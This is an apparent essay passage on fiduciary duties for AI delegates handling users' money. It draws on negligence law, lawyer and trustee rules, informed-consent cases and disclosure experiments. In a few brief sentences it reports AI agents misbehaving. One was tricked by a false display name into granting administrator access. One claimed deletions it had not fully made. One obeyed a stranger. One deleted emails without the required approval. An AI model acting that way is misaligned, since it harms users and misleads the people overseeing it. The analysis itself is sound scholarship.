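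Using the **best available system** as the baseline would push developers to improve, but it would also put every deployer except the market leader in breach. *Bolam* never required the highest expert skill. It also isn't clear which system is best. A rival might cause $400,000 of ordinary losses a year but never cash in a pension by mistake, and many savers would prefer it to a system that sometimes makes that mistake but has lower total losses.

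Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), proposes that the competence required of a system should depend on what it was built to do and what it can actually do. He thinks a user may reasonably expect something different from a "doctor bot" than from a doctor. He also considers how a company markets its system, and would not let the company disclaim its duties in standard terms of service. If a company advertises its system as a pension adviser, clients can therefore expect an adviser's care, and if the system chooses funds better than most advisers, they can expect that level of skill too.

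Read literally, Marks's test would set a lower standard for a delegate that sometimes confuses $5,000 with a whole pension, because accurate reading is beyond its abilities. Negligence law mostly avoids this problem with people. Extra knowledge can raise the standard a court applies to a defendant, but inexperience doesn't lower it, except for groups such as children. If Marks's test is applied to software in the same way, it comes close to the professional standard for whatever work the deployer advertises, and is higher where the system is demonstrably better. A deployer that knows its delegate can't handle withdrawals safely should not let it process them.

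### Checking, keeping to limits and handing over

The Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires a trustee to make a reasonable effort to verify relevant facts. An AI delegate would need to check balances against the bank's records and confirm who is giving it instructions. Cheong and colleagues describe a case where a false display name was enough to get an agent to hand over administrator access. The delegate must also confirm that it has done what it reports. Another agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names, but it had removed them from one file and still held them in the current session.

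The duty of care includes limits on scope for the same reason that the tugs should have taken shelter. Hand thought that a sound barge would probably have survived the gale, but that a master shouldn't expose his tow to every danger it might survive. Similarly, a delegate that usually gets inheritance tax right perhaps should not file the return. Building such limits into the surrounding software is safer than relying on the model's judgment. In the same collection of cases, one agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger, but obeyed the stranger without doing so.

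Some decisions should go to a human, but the delegate may be bad at spotting them. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were in some cases worse at telling which tasks they could solve. Fixed triggers help, such as a large sum or an irreversible step.

The human also needs time to think. A trustee who delegates investment decisions must choose the agent carefully, set the terms and review its work periodically. Under the Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003), the trustee can remain liable for the agent's decisions if the terms force disputes into arbitration, so a trustee using commercial software should read the contract. ZwillGen imagines one adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 AI-managed accounts, and concludes that she exercises practically no judgment over any particular decision. If each referral takes twelve minutes, she can handle about 800 in a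 160-hour month, so a delegate that refers one client in twelve each month would take up all of her time.

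## When a client's wishes and interests differ

A confirmation step can stop a delegate from cashing in a pension by mistake, but it doesn't help when the client confirms a bad choice. Suppose a 61-year-old woman has $300,000 in savings and draws $15,000 a year from it. She tells her adviser to sell everything and lend the money to her brother-in-law's brewery, which has lost money three years in a row.

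The adviser has a duty to act for her benefit, which could mean four different things. He could aim for her momentary satisfaction by telling her the idea is generous. He could carry out her stated instructions by selling the funds and sending the money. He could serve her considered preferences, meaning what she would choose if she understood the facts and had time to think. She wants to help her family but also to keep her house, and after an hour with the brewery's accounts she might decide to lend $20,000 instead. Or he could pursue her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, whether or not she would agree with him. He might then decide she should lend nothing.

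A fiduciary can easily tell whether his client is pleased and what she has asked for. Her considered preferences take some guesswork, and he can be quite wrong about her welfare, since a rift with her sister might hurt her more than a smaller pension would. The main professions differ on whether the legal goal is to serve her requests, her considered preferences or her welfare, and on who decides, but none of them makes her momentary satisfaction the goal.

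### Lawyers argue first and then take instructions

The American Bar Association writes model rules of professional conduct, which each state can adopt or amend. Under Rule 1.2, a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and consult her about the means. The client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, whether to plead guilty, give up a jury trial or testify. According to the comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical and tactical questions, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to other people. The rule doesn't settle who wins a dispute over means. If the two can't agree, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may dismiss him.

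The U.S. Supreme Court case *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) is a hard test of the client's authority. Prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, didn't believe him and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping to save him from execution, but the jury returned three death verdicts.

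The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three, and McCoy did not have to show that the strategy had hurt him. The Court held that whether to admit guilt was McCoy's choice, even though English may well have been right about the best way to avoid a death sentence. A defendant may care more about not admitting that he killed his family, or may prefer a small hope of acquittal to life in prison. The Court distinguished *Florida v. Nixon*, in which the defendant had barely responded when his lawyer proposed to concede guilt, and complained only after the trial. A lawyer therefore has more discretion when a client stays silent than when she objects. The decision rests on a constitutional right of criminal defendants, so it doesn't bind a financial adviser, but Rule 1.2 divides authority in much the same way.

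A lawyer who follows a client's instructions still has to tell her when they are bad. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice. Under the comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, he shouldn't hold back advice because she will find it unpalatable, though he may try to keep up her morale and put the advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits". This guidance would have helped the widow's accountant, who told her she had a good eye.

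The lawyer can usually wait for the client to ask before giving advice. If he knows that she plans something connected with the case that is likely to have serious legal consequences for her, he may have to advise her without being asked. He ordinarily has no duty to give advice that she has said she doesn't want, but Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) points out that he must pass on material information even if she would rather not hear it.

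In an article on settlement decisions, Kim imagines a client who insists on going to trial and refuses a settlement that her lawyer strongly recommends, even though her injury claim has turned out to be worth much less than he first thought. He cannot accept the settlement for her, but he can carry on or withdraw. Rule 1.16, in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, allows withdrawal when the client insists on something that he finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, though a court can order him to stay. If he leaves, he must take reasonable steps to protect her, such as giving notice, allowing her time to find another lawyer and handing over her papers. If he carries on, he may not help with conduct that he knows is criminal or fraudulent, even if she tells him to.

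### Trustees answer to the settlor

A trustee's instructions come from the settlor, the person who created the trust, and the beneficiary may dislike them. A father who thinks his son is reckless can leave him money in a spendthrift trust. The son can't sell or pledge his future payments, and his creditors generally can't seize them before he receives them. If the son demands the whole fund at once to open a nightclub and the terms don't allow it, the trustee must refuse, even if the trustee thinks the nightclub would do well.

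American courts can hold a beneficiary to the settlor's timetable even without a spendthrift clause. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father's will gave his son $10,000 at twenty-one, another $10,000 at twenty-five and the rest at thirty. Nobody else had a claim to the money. The son took the first payment and sued for the remainder before he turned twenty-five. The Massachusetts court made him wait, because the father was free to attach lawful conditions to his own gift. An English court would probably have given him the money, because under *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) an adult who is solely and fully entitled to a trust fund can demand it early, whatever the settlor intended.

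The American rule enforces the settlor's opinion of what is good for the beneficiary, which may be decades out of date. The best defence of the rule is that the money was the father's, and the son could hardly have complained if he had received nothing. That defence doesn't apply to the woman and the brewery, because the savings are her own. It also wouldn't apply to an AI delegate managing a user's own money, even if her parents or employer had paid for the software and chosen its settings.

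### Patients can refuse treatment but can't order it

Doctors once had much more say over their patients than lawyers had over their clients. In 1992 the bioethicists Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel set out four models of the relationship between doctor and patient, in a paper that the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* calls influential. The models are easiest to compare on a single case, such as that of a singer with a throat tumour. Surgery gives her the best chance of survival but would ruin her voice, while radiotherapy is somewhat riskier but would probably spare it.

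A doctor who follows the paternalistic model recommends surgery and steers the patient towards it, because he considers survival the objectively better outcome. Under the informative model, he gives her the figures for both treatments and carries out the one she picks. An interpretive doctor doubts that she knows yet what she wants, so he asks what singing means to her and what she would do without it, and helps her find the treatment that fits. A deliberative doctor tells her he thinks she is undervaluing the extra years and tries to persuade her, but leaves the choice to her. Roughly, the paternalistic doctor serves her welfare, the informative doctor her instructions and the interpretive doctor her considered preferences. The deliberative doctor tries to bring her preferences closer to what he believes is good for her.

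The Emanuels favoured the deliberative model. Under that model, a frightened patient may defer to her doctor's values because he controls her treatment, even though he has no special training in how to live. But a doctor who follows the informative model can also fail her, by treating the first preference she states as her settled view.

*Interpretations of legal criteria for involuntary psychiatric admission* describes the assumption that the patient will eventually share the doctor's assessment and be thankful for what he did. A doctor who believes this has a subtler defence of paternalism than "doctor knows best", because he can override what the patient says today while claiming to serve what she will want later. An adviser or a developer could misuse the idea of considered preferences in the same way, so an inference about what someone would want on reflection needs some evidence from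 her own life.

In a fifth, "instrumental" model, the doctor pursues some goal other than the patient's, such as scientific progress. This model appears in the literature mainly as a warning. *A Comprehensive Review of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* applies that warning to hospitals that use AI to save money rather than to help the patient. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025) reports an attempt to make GPT-4, an older language model, emulate the Emanuels' models. Whoever chooses such a system's style also decides how much weight the patient's own view carries.

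A competent adult has a legal right to refuse treatment, such as a blood transfusion she objects to for religious reasons, even if she will probably die without it. She has no matching right to demand treatment. In *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005), the English Court of Appeal explained that a doctor need not provide a treatment he considers clinically unjustified, although he should offer to arrange a second opinion. So the singer can refuse the operation, but she can't make a surgeon perform one he thinks would harm her.

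### Whether satisfied patients do better

Refusing a patient's request may cost a hospital money. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* explains that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, offers hospitals financial incentives for higher patient ratings. These incentives would be harmless if patients' satisfaction closely tracked their welfare.

Fenton, Jerant, Bertakis and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, studied 51,946 adults in a national American survey that followed each person for two years. In the first year, respondents rated their doctors on listening, explaining, showing respect and spending enough time, and gave their health care an overall score. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for income, insurance, chronic illness, self-reported health and the first year's spending,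 among other things.

In the second year, the most satisfied patients had 8% lower odds of an emergency visit but 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They spent 8.8% more on health care overall and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. The researchers also had death records through 2006 for a subgroup of 36,428 people. In this subgroup, the most satisfied patients had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

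One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests, drugs and operations they don't need, some of which do harm. The study can't establish this, because it is observational and none of its five questions covered whether the doctor had agreed to a request. Another possible explanation is that people with serious illnesses see their doctors more often, get on better with them and die sooner. A survey is unlikely to capture every difference in health. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which analysed 10,157 adults from later years of the same survey, found that healthier people were more satisfied, which counts against the simplest version of this second explanation. But it also found that people with higher health care spending were more satisfied, which is consistent with both explanations, because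 illness and unnecessary treatment both cost money.

Xu, Buta, Anhang Price and colleagues (2015) raised a more damaging objection when they reanalysed the survey and death records. The link between satisfaction and mortality appeared for deaths that medical care could not have prevented, but was not statistically significant for deaths it could have prevented. That pattern would be unlikely if needless treatment were killing satisfied patients. More than half of respondents also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year, so a single rating is a weak guide to the care someone received until 2006.

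Other research suggests the opposite. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a literature review, cites a study by Boulding and colleagues in which satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning was associated with fewer readmissions within 30 days. Tsai and colleagues found that major surgery at highly rated hospitals cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient over 30 days. Patients are probably better at judging whether a nurse explained how to look after a wound than whether they needed the operation.

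The evidence suggests that patient satisfaction is an unreliable measure of welfare, especially when patients can't judge the treatment, though it doesn't justify telling hospitals that pleasing patients kills them. A developer who measures an AI delegate only by its users' ratings has the same problem.

### Deciding for someone who can't

The rules change when a person can't make the decision herself, and someone else must choose for her by one of two tests. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to choose what she would have chosen. Under a best-interests test, he does what is best for her. Suppose a man with advanced dementia gave $100 a month to a donkey sanctuary for thirty years. Substituted judgment favours continuing the gifts, while a best-interests test that takes a narrow view of his interests favours spending the money on his care, since he no longer knows about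 the donkeys.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, uses a best-interests test that includes a good deal of substituted judgment. Under section 4, the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's decision. The decision-maker must also involve the person as far as reasonably possible and, where practicable, consult carers and anyone the person has named. The Act doesn't rank these factors, so the decision-maker must consider the man's love of donkeys but isn't bound by it. A separate section lets someone who manages the man's property under a lasting power of attorney continue gifts to a charity he used to support, if they are reasonable for the size of his estate.

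The American model statute on powers of attorney ranks a principal's wishes above her interests. An agent must follow her reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. This rule is more predictable when she has left good evidence of her wishes, but it can bind her to a view she formed before she knew what an illness would be like.

The Act also makes it hard to reach this stage. It presumes that everyone has capacity, and an unwise decision alone doesn't rebut that presumption. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to choose her lunch and her carer but not to decide whether to sell her house.

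American lawyers have recently moved in the same direction. In February 2026, the American Bar Association's House of Delegates replaced Rule 1.14, on clients with "diminished capacity", according to the ABA's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026). The ABA Journal's *Model Rules changes aim to help avoid ableism* reports that the states had yet to adopt the new wording. By June, several were considering it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* (2026).

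The State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* (2026) sets out new text that allows a lawyer to take protective action only if he reasonably believes that his client has substantial difficulty understanding information or making decisions, even with support; that she risks substantial harm unless somebody acts; and that she can't adequately protect herself. He may then do what is reasonably necessary, such as consulting her family or asking her to reconsider after a pause. Guardianship is a last resort. If someone else asks a court to appoint a guardian and the client objects, her lawyer may not argue for the appointment, even if he thinks she needs one.

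Stinson's *The Legal Ethics Project* (2026) discusses an entrepreneur whose lawyer of twenty years has noticed that she processes things more slowly, forgets earlier conversations and asks what he would do. The column advises him to keep explaining until she reaches her own sensible decision. He may suggest that she get help, but in almost all circumstances he needs her consent to share confidential information. An AI delegate with years of a user's messages might notice a similar change. It could also mistake tiredness for decline, or fail to notice that the user's son had started typing on her account. Alerting her family over a false alarm would betray her confidence and might start the guardianship proceedings that the new rule tries to avoid.

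### What to do about the brewery

Across the professions, a fiduciary must warn a competent adult against a bad choice and may usually decline to help with it, but can rarely override it. The main exception is the trustee, who can override a beneficiary's choice because he is enforcing the conditions of someone else's gift.

The woman with $300,000 gives no sign of lacking capacity. Her adviser should tell her plainly that she could lose all of it, that she would have nothing to replace the $15,000 a year, and that she could lend $20,000 instead. He should also ask why she wants to lend the whole sum. If she believes the loan is as safe as a bank deposit, her instruction is based on a mistake she would want him to correct. If she knows the brewery may fail and wants to save her sister's livelihood anyway, she is making an expensive gift, which she is allowed to do. If the brother-in-law is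 sitting beside her during the call, the adviser should try to speak to her alone, because the wish may not be hers.

If she understands all this and still insists, he can make the transfer and keep a record of his warning. Or he can decline to arrange the loan and return control of her savings, so that she can do it herself or find someone else. He must not stall until the brewery fails, or send $20,000 and blame the bank. Either would repeat English's mistake with McCoy, and he would also be hiding it from her.

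An AI delegate could follow the same steps, but it would need to be more careful about delay. The new Rule 1.14 treats a pause for reconsideration as a protective measure for clients who have trouble deciding, and a delegate that held every large transfer for a week would impose that measure on everybody. Letting the user choose the delay when she sets the system up would be more respectful. But under the lawyers' rules a client can revoke an advance authorisation at any time, and if the user could revoke the delay in the same way, she could cancel it on the afternoon she wants to send the money. Making the cancellation take a few days would prevent this, but it would also put her earlier preference above her present one, and she would need to have clearly agreed to that.

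Refusal by software can also restrict a client more than refusal by a lawyer, because a client whose lawyer withdraws can hire one who thinks differently. If most banks built their assistants on the same two or three models, and all of them declined, the woman would in practice be unable to lend her own money to her family. A deployer whose delegate won't arrange the loan should therefore give her a way to make the transfer without the delegate.

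## Informed consent and what disclosure can cure

The woman with the brewery may make an expensive mistake with her own savings if she understands what she is agreeing to. Lawyers call this informed consent, which a principal gives after learning the facts material to her choice. It can allow a fiduciary to expose her to a risk, such as an operation or a bad loan, or to act despite a conflict of interest. Courts developed most of the law on consent to risk in medical cases.

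### From permission to information

In January 1908, Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach complaint, and a doctor found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether and told several staff members that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed the tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

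In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hosp* (1914), Judge Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that every adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". A surgeon who operates without consent therefore commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants. Scholars have long doubted whether the case deserves its fame, and *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) uses the hospital's archive to suggest another reading.

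The law of assault helps a patient who never agreed to a procedure, but it does little for one who agreed without knowing that it could paralyse him. LSU Law's *Informed Consent* quotes Professor Katz, who dates litigation over missing information to the California Court of Appeal's 1957 decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had severe leg cramps. Doctors injected dye into his aorta to find a blockage, and he woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. The doctors admitted that they had not explained the risks.

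The court said a doctor is liable if he withholds facts the patient needs to give intelligent consent, and that he may not play down known dangers to obtain that consent. But it left him some discretion, because a list of every remote risk might frighten an anxious patient into refusing a necessary operation. It did not explain how a doctor could use that discretion and still disclose everything necessary.

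### Two tests for what a patient must hear

Most American courts used a professional-practice test, which required doctors to disclose whatever other doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit replaced it with a test that required doctors to disclose material risks.

Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. Dr Spence recommended removing part of a vertebra and did not mention the risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. When Canterbury's mother phoned to ask whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that it was bad practice to tell patients about the risk, because they might refuse surgery they needed.

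The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and they thought the choice belonged to the patient. A surgeon knows how often the operation causes paralysis, but his training doesn't equip him to judge whether relief from back pain is worth a 1% chance of it. The judges held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant. To win damages, the patient must also show that a prudent person in his position would have refused the treatment. This protects doctors from hindsight, though a patient with sincere but unusual reasons for refusing could lose.

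The professional-practice and material-risk tests lead to opposite results when applied to the facts of *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders do not fit through the pelvis. In 1,000 such emergencies, about 110 mothers haemorrhage and 38 have the most severe kind of tear. About two babies have nerve damage in the arm, and fewer than one dies or develops cerebral palsy because the umbilical cord is trapped. Staff can free about 700 of the 1,000 babies by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. A planned caesarean carries almost no risk for the baby and very little for the mother.

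Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about the risk of shoulder dystocia. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but didn't ask about specific risks. McLellan testified that most women would ask for a caesarean if she raised the subject, and that she didn't think caesareans were in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for up to twelve minutes. He has cerebral palsy.

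Montgomery lost twice in the Scottish courts under the professional-practice test. Expert witnesses for the hospital considered McLellan's silence reasonable, and the judges focused on the very small risk of grave injury to the baby. The UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery. It asked what a reasonable woman in her position would want to know, and what McLellan should have realised that Montgomery herself would want to know. On that test, the important figure was the 9–10% chance of a frightening emergency. McLellan's own evidence also supported Montgomery's case, because a risk that would lead most women to choose differently is plainly material to their choice.

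The judges held that a percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material. For example, a 1% risk of hoarseness matters more to a singer than to an accountant. They also held that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature on a form. She may withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to prevent the patient from making a choice the doctor considers wrong. She doesn't have to discuss the risks with a patient who makes it clear that he would rather not.

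In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered treatments that a doctor doesn't mention to a patient. Mr McCulloch, aged 39, had been in hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of doctors supported the cardiologist's decision, and his family lost the case.

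The court gave the example of a doctor who identifies ten possible treatments and considers only four of them reasonable. She must explain the four, with the advantages and material risks of each. She need not mention the other six if responsible doctors would support her in ruling them out. So a professional standard determines which treatments she must discuss, and the patient's needs determine what she must say about them. This is sensible, because a doctor shouldn't have to present a treatment she thinks is wrong, and listing all ten might make it harder for the patient to consider the four reasonable ones. But the patient can't check what was left out, and so depends on the doctor having no private reason to shorten the list.

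### Consent to a conflict of interest

The adviser who earns $300 when the saver buys a particular fund has a private reason to recommend it. The saver can legally consent to the commission, but the requirements for this consent are stricter than those for ordinary permission to act.

Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's restatement sets the conditions for valid consent to an agent's conduct. The adviser must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly with the saver. He can leave out facts she has made clear she already knows or doesn't want to know. Her consent must concern either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of his work. She could validly agree that he may keep commissions of up to $300 from fund companies if he reports each one, but not that he may put himself first whenever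 he likes. The section covers only the duties of loyalty and confidentiality, so her consent to the commission doesn't excuse a careless choice of fund.

DeMott (2015), the law professor who led the drafting of the restatement, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* why consent to disloyalty must be specific. She writes that a general grant of authority continues to bind the client to later deals, even ones the client would by then prefer to avoid. But she compares consent to disloyalty to a victim's consent to an intentional wrong, which counts only if the victim was actually willing for that conduct to occur. For example, a boxer's consent to being punched in the ring doesn't cover a punch in the car park.

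Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if he acts for one client directly against another, or if there is a significant risk that his other duties or his own interests will materially limit his work for a client. He may continue only if he reasonably believes he can still represent each affected client competently and diligently, no law forbids it, and the clients are not bringing claims against each other in the same proceeding. Each affected client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing.

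Even full disclosure can't cure some conflicts. A couple may be able to share a lawyer when they buy a house, but the lawyer can't represent both of them when one sues the other, even if they both consent. Their consent is also not enough if the lawyer can't reasonably believe that he will represent them both properly. Some statutes also prevent clients from waiving certain protections.

### How people respond to a disclosed conflict

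These rules assume that a client who knows about a conflict can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for closer estimates. Each received suggestions from an adviser who had examined the jars at leisure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The researchers disclosed the incentive for high estimates to only some of the participants.

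Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Participants discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not nearly enough. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less than participants who weren't told about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had fair warning.

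Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest made participants trust the advice less, yet could make them more likely to follow it. The experiments used medical scenarios and choices with real payoffs, including some in which the adviser gained if the participant picked the worse of two lotteries. Participants felt pressure to comply because refusing would have looked like an accusation, and some felt obliged to help the adviser get paid. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else, or when participants could decide in private or change their minds later.

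Other results are more favorable to disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. In a field experiment with about 1,900 patients, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent some of them a pre-appointment letter about their doctor's payments from industry. Those who got it knew more about the payments but trusted their doctors no less and kept their appointments just as often.

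The coin experiment involved small sums and strangers with no reputation to protect, so its figures don't apply to pensions. Still, none of this evidence shows clients becoming good at correcting for biased advice. Disclosure seems to help mostly by discouraging advisers from taking commissions they would have to explain.

These experiments used human advisers. With software, the staff who decide how heavily to weight a commission might feel licensed to exaggerate, although the software itself doesn't. Users may find it less awkward to refuse a program than a person, but they would have the same trouble working out how much to discount its advice.

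### Options the user never sees

Software companies usually ask for consent by having the user tick a box before she starts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Such terms are therefore almost no evidence that the user understood a conflict of interest, whether or not they can disclaim the deployer's duties altogether.

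Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that a user may let her AI delegate accept a website's terms and conditions without pausing for her approval. If those terms disclose a commission to the deployer, she has not seen the disclosure. Section 8.06 requires the principal's own consent, and it would make little sense for a delegate to approve its deployer's conflict of interest on her behalf.

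Reading the terms wouldn't solve the problem either. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if she dislikes the terms. She may not see the options that a delegate rejected. They imagine a travel agent program that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

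Suppose the affiliated hotel costs $190 a night and pays the deployer a $19 commission, while a better-reviewed hotel nearby costs $140. A notice that the deployer "may earn a commission" is true, but the user can't learn from it that she is about to spend an extra $50 a night on a hotel with worse reviews. To make an informed choice, she needs to see the $19 commission and the $140 hotel on the same screen.

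The delegate has to shorten the list, since users don't want to read about 400 hotels. The UK Supreme Court accepted that doctors may also narrow the options they present, but it was deferring to clinical judgment, and a commission doesn't justify the same deference. A deployer that earns money from some of the options should therefore always show the best one that pays it nothing. It can't defend leaving that hotel out on the ground that most users would book it if they saw it, which is much the same argument McLellan made about caesareans.

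### Standing authority and fresh confirmation

A deployer could avoid the problems of advance consent by making its delegate ask before every act, but approval fatigue would leave the user with very little protection. Suppose the delegate takes 200 small actions a day, and one in 2,000 would harm her. She would see a harmful request about once every ten days, and by then she would probably be approving requests without reading them. The deployer would still have a thorough record of her consent.

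Users also tend to turn approval requests off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent work. Watching may suit a programmer, who can read the code as it appears, but a pension client can't supervise trades in the same way.

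Agency law doesn't require the principal to approve each act. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, an agent has authority if he reasonably believes, when he acts, that the principal wants him to, based on what she has told or shown him. The authority ends if circumstances change so much that he should realise she would no longer agree. For example, an AI delegate told to reorder dog food every month should stop if it files a vet's letter saying the dog has died. The principal can also revoke the authority, whatever the contract says, with narrow exceptions.

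Giving an agent broad authority to act doesn't amount to consenting to a conflict of interest. DeMott describes *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, in which travellers bid for hotel rooms and the website kept the difference when it could get a room for less. The travellers claimed that the website was their agent and should have told them it was keeping the difference. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because it didn't accept that the website was their agent. But if a delegate does owe its user loyalty, a user who lets it spend up to $150 on a room hasn't thereby agreed that the deployer may keep $40 when the room costs $110.

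The official comments to Rule 1.7 offer the best guide to advance consent to conflicts. The more fully a lawyer explains the kinds of conflict that may arise and the harm they could do, the more likely the client's consent is to be effective. Open-ended consent is ordinarily ineffective. It is more likely to be effective if the client is experienced and has a separate lawyer to advise her on it, but very few users of a shopping assistant will have such a lawyer.

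A user's advance consent to a class of acts by an AI delegate could reasonably count as informed if she can tell what the class includes, knows the most it could cost her and what the deployer earns from it, and can easily stop it. An instruction to buy her usual groceries from the cheapest shop, for up to $120 a week, would pass if the deployer takes no commission or has told her the rate. She can spend no more than $120 a week, and she can return a wrong item. An instruction to "manage my money sensibly" probably authorises the delegate to pay the gas bill, but it doesn't authorise moving her money into a fund run by the deployer's parent company, because she had no reason to expect that.

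Genasci Smith and colleagues would require fresh consent for certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive fields such as financial services, and informed consent before a company used the user's data for anything beyond her instructions. They reject requiring human approval for everything, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The field is a rough guide to the stakes, though. Moving $12 between the user's own accounts is a financial act that hardly needs fresh consent, while a delegate booking a holiday might disclose her HIV status to a travel insurer.

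The act itself would be a better guide to when a delegate should ask again. It should ask before moving a large sum or taking an irreversible step, which are also obvious reasons to hand a decision to a human professional. The same applies before it reveals something the user has kept private, gives up a legal right, or acts under a conflict of interest she hasn't heard about. If the saver with the $200,000 pension has agreed to a mix of funds, the delegate could sell $500 of one to buy another without asking. It should ask before sending $20,000 to a new payee. It should also ask before buying any fund that pays its deployer, unless she has already agreed to commissions of that type and size.

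The medical exception to informed consent for emergencies could also apply to delegates. If a delegate detects a stranger emptying the saver's account at three in the morning, it could freeze her card without asking her first, because she can reverse that when she wakes up. Moving her savings to another bank would go further than the emergency requires.

A request for confirmation should be short enough to read and include whatever might change the principal's mind, such as the amount, the payee, the deployer's commission and the best alternative. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people feel pressured to follow the advice, so the principal should be able to answer later, outside the conversation in which the delegate made its recommendation.

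Like the limits on a delegate's scope, this check is safer if something outside the delegate enforces it. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her agent, running on the open-source framework OpenClaw, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It deleted emails without waiting. A bank that holds a large transfer until the client confirms it in the bank's own app would stop the payment even if the client's delegate never asked for approval.

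## Suitability rules and best-interest rules in financial advice

In the United States, whether someone who recommends investments owes clients a fiduciary duty depends mostly on their licence. A broker-dealer, or broker, sells investments and usually earns a commission on each sale. An investment adviser charges for the advice itself, often a yearly percentage of the client's savings, and is a fiduciary under federal law. One person can hold both licences and switch between the two roles. Brokers worked for decades under a lighter standard called suitability. Since 2020 they have had to meet a stricter one, Regulation Best Interest, for recommendations to ordinary households.

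Suppose a 45-year-old has $100,000 to invest for 20 years. She can choose between two funds that track the same share index and earn 6% a year before fees. One charges 0.05% a year and leaves her with about $317,700. The other charges 1.05%, pays the person who recommends it, and leaves her with about $262,800. Both funds are suitable for someone her age who is saving for retirement, even though the extra fee costs her $54,900, a quarter of what she would have gained in the cheaper fund.

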